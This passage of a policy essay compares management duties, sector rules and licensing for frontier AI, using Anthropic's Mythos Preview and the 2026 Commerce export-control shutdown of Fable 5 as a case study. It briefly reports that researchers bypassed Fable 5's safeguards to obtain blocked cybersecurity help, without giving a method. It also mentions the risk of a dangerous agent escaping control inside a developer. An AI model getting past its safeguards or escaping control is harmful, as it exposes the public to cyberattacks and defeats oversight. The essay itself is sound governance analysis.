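Supporters of licensing can reply that the burden of proof should fall on the developer. The regulator would still need a public standard, because without one a developer can't tell whether to improve its safeguards, run more tests or give up on the release.

A government could also start with the dangers that are easiest to test, such as hacking, where a tester can see whether an attack works. It could require approval for models whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold, and use management duties to cover loss of control until better tests exist. But the risks that are hardest to measure, which may be among the worst, would then get weaker protection.

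### Barriers to entry and capture

Khan describes evaluations and audits as a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier. Suppose a startup spends $100 million a month and has no product besides the model under review. A 30-day review costs it another $100 million before it earns anything, whereas an established developer still has revenue from its older models.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's proposed rules cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The startup in the example would still have to comply, but it could plan for a review of known length. Reviewers could also begin testing while the startup was finishing the model.

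Rules are harder to defend when they are secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the voluntary framework. The big companies that had seen the rules could prepare for them, while their smaller competitors had to guess what the rules were.

Large companies may also gain too much influence over the regulator, a problem known as capture. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop some of its measurements with the companies it measures. Capture can also weaken management duties, but companies have more to gain from capturing an approval process, because a standard that delays a rival's release is worth a lot of money.

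Public consultation and written reasons for each change would make this influence easier to see. Khan also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government would need to pay enough to recruit them and to stop them from treating the job as a step towards working for a developer.

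### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also classify restrictions on open release, or on access through a developer's servers, as an administrative prior restraint. A licensing law would therefore face a serious court challenge even if the weights had no protection.

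Such a law could still survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a government that reviews films in advance must bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and allow prompt judicial review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have similar protections, since the Secretary must justify the order at a hearing and the developer can challenge it in court. A system that let officials delay an application for months without giving reasons would be much more vulnerable.

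The president also needs authorization from Congress to create a licensing system. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed with Lawfare why the executive branch has no clear authority to require vetting before release. The president can still use an executive order to ask developers to cooperate.

### Abuse of power

Officials who can hold up a company's main product can demand things that have nothing to do with safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could begin by asking for reasonable safety measures and end up restricting speech. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the left-leaning Center for American Progress similarly points out that under secret rules, the government could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

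The main defence against misuse of the power to block a model is to limit what officials can do and make them explain their decisions. Anthropic's framework includes options to make the agency sue for penalties instead of imposing them itself, and to hold equally capable models to the same standards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence.

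These limits would help, but they work more slowly than the AI market moves. A developer that wins in court after two months may already have lost its customers to a rival. So companies may give in to an improper demand rather than challenge it, particularly if they expect to need approval for their next model.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

A US licence can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

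If open models match closed ones after six months, blocking a closed model for a year keeps its abilities away from attackers for only about six months. For the rest of the year, attackers could use an open model while law-abiding customers were still denied the closed one. A shutdown order wouldn't stop attackers from using the open model, because nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers.

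The delay can still be valuable if the developer warns defenders early. The delay is more valuable for a model far ahead of its competitors than for one that matches them.

A dangerous agent that escapes control inside a US company can do harm even if no open model can match it. A US licence can reduce that risk, but it does nothing about an equally dangerous agent at a company abroad, which is why some supporters of strict controls also want an international agreement.

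### Management duties, sector rules and licensing compared

| | Management duties | Sector-specific rules | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge the regulator needs** | How to tell a serious safety plan from a superficial one | How harm happens in one field and who could stop it | Whether a particular model is safe enough |
| **Point of intervention** | Inside the developer, from planning to use | Where people use the model, or where an attacker needs money, materials or access | Before training or release, with power to withdraw permission later |
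| **Burden** | Staff, tests, records and audits at a few developers | Spread over many firms, including some that don't use AI | Delay for every covered model, which hurts new developers most |
| **Typical failure** | The company follows a weak plan | No regulator covers the harm, or one supplier ignores the rules | Officials approve a dangerous model, block a safe one or misuse their power |
| **Fit to rare catastrophe** | Can find new dangers early, but may leave the company to decide how much risk to accept | Good where an attack depends on something scarce, poor for loss of control inside a developer | Good if tests can identify the dangerous models, otherwise little better than a delay |

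Licensing doesn't remove the need for management-system and sector-specific regulation. A regulator deciding on a licence will rely heavily on the developer's own tests and records, which are more trustworthy if the developer already has a working management system. Since any regulator will sometimes approve a dangerous model, banks and hospitals still need their own protection.

### How each approach would handle Claude Mythos Preview

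In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that the model discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

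| | Management duties | Sector-specific rules | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Anthropic tests for hacking ability, compares the results with its own thresholds and protects the weights from theft | Banks, hospitals and utilities prepare to fix flaws faster and recover from attacks | Anthropic submits its evidence and waits while officials test the model |
| **At release** | Anthropic chooses who gets access and reports on the risks | Sector regulators warn their firms, and defenders seek early access | Officials refuse, approve or limit the release, perhaps to named defenders |
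| **After release** | Anthropic watches for misuse, reports incidents and updates its plan | Firms install fixes, and regulators test whether they can withstand an attack | Officials review major changes and can withdraw permission |

California's SB 53 already required Anthropic to follow its own framework, but a developer with a more permissive framework could have released a model like Mythos Preview to everyone and still complied with the law.

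Publishing details of a model that can break into most computers could also help attackers, so the FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay its public report when it releases a model confidentially for security reasons. The developer would still have to send the report to the government at or before release. Outsiders could not criticize the decision until the report was published, but officials would at least know about the model.

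Sector-specific rules would have put no duty on Anthropic. They would have helped most if regulators had known about the model early, since fixing thousands of flaws takes time. British financial authorities published their warning about frontier models and cyberattacks on May 15, the month after Anthropic restricted the model. A small hospital outside Project Glasswing would have had no early access and little money for security staff. To help such organizations, the June executive order directed agencies to make security tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

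Under licensing, a cautious regulator would probably have made much the same decision as Anthropic and allowed access only for selected defenders, but Anthropic couldn't have changed that decision alone. The harder decision came on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A regulator would have had to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

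### What the government did

The government took no public action to restrict Mythos Preview. Its most forceful step concerned Fable 5 and a restricted companion model, Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had tried to block.

On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

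In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters (2026). Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also hurt security, because defenders in allied countries lost the models too.

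The government's legal basis for the order was weak. Commerce had often sent private letters requiring licences for exports of chips to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains two weaknesses. First, the regulation that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Second, the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States apply when a company "releases" the technology, but Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or code.

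Commerce could argue that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This argument would probably fail, according to the essay, because the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner ordinary compiled software as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. A company that used AI for legal work sued over the order on June 23. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

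Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers couldn't learn from them what a safe release required.

OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving an order. On June 26, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank calls the result "de facto licensing" because a developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic could hardly treat a request as voluntary. Though a strong critic of the administration, it concedes that the action against Anthropic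 may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside could check whether it was.

The administration finalized its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. In about four months, the United States had gone from an order that disclaimed licensing to something close to approval before release, without a law or a public standard.

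A proper licensing system might have avoided the shutdown. Amazon's researchers found the weakness within days of the release, so government testers might well have found it in a month of testing beforehand. But to settle the dispute, officials would still have had to decide whether the weakness mattered if other models could do the same things, and that requires a standard for acceptable risk as well as a good test.

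The FRONTIER Act would have made the order harder to justify. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyberweapon only if the help isn't otherwise publicly available. Anthropic disputed that this condition was met, and could have made that argument at a hearing. The time limits would have mattered less, since the shutdown lasted 19 days, shorter than both the bill's 45-day limit and the 30 days the Atlantic Council recommends.

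However, the bill might not prevent a repeat. It makes emergency orders the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter relied on the danger of foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same danger and use export controls again, without a hearing or an expiry date.
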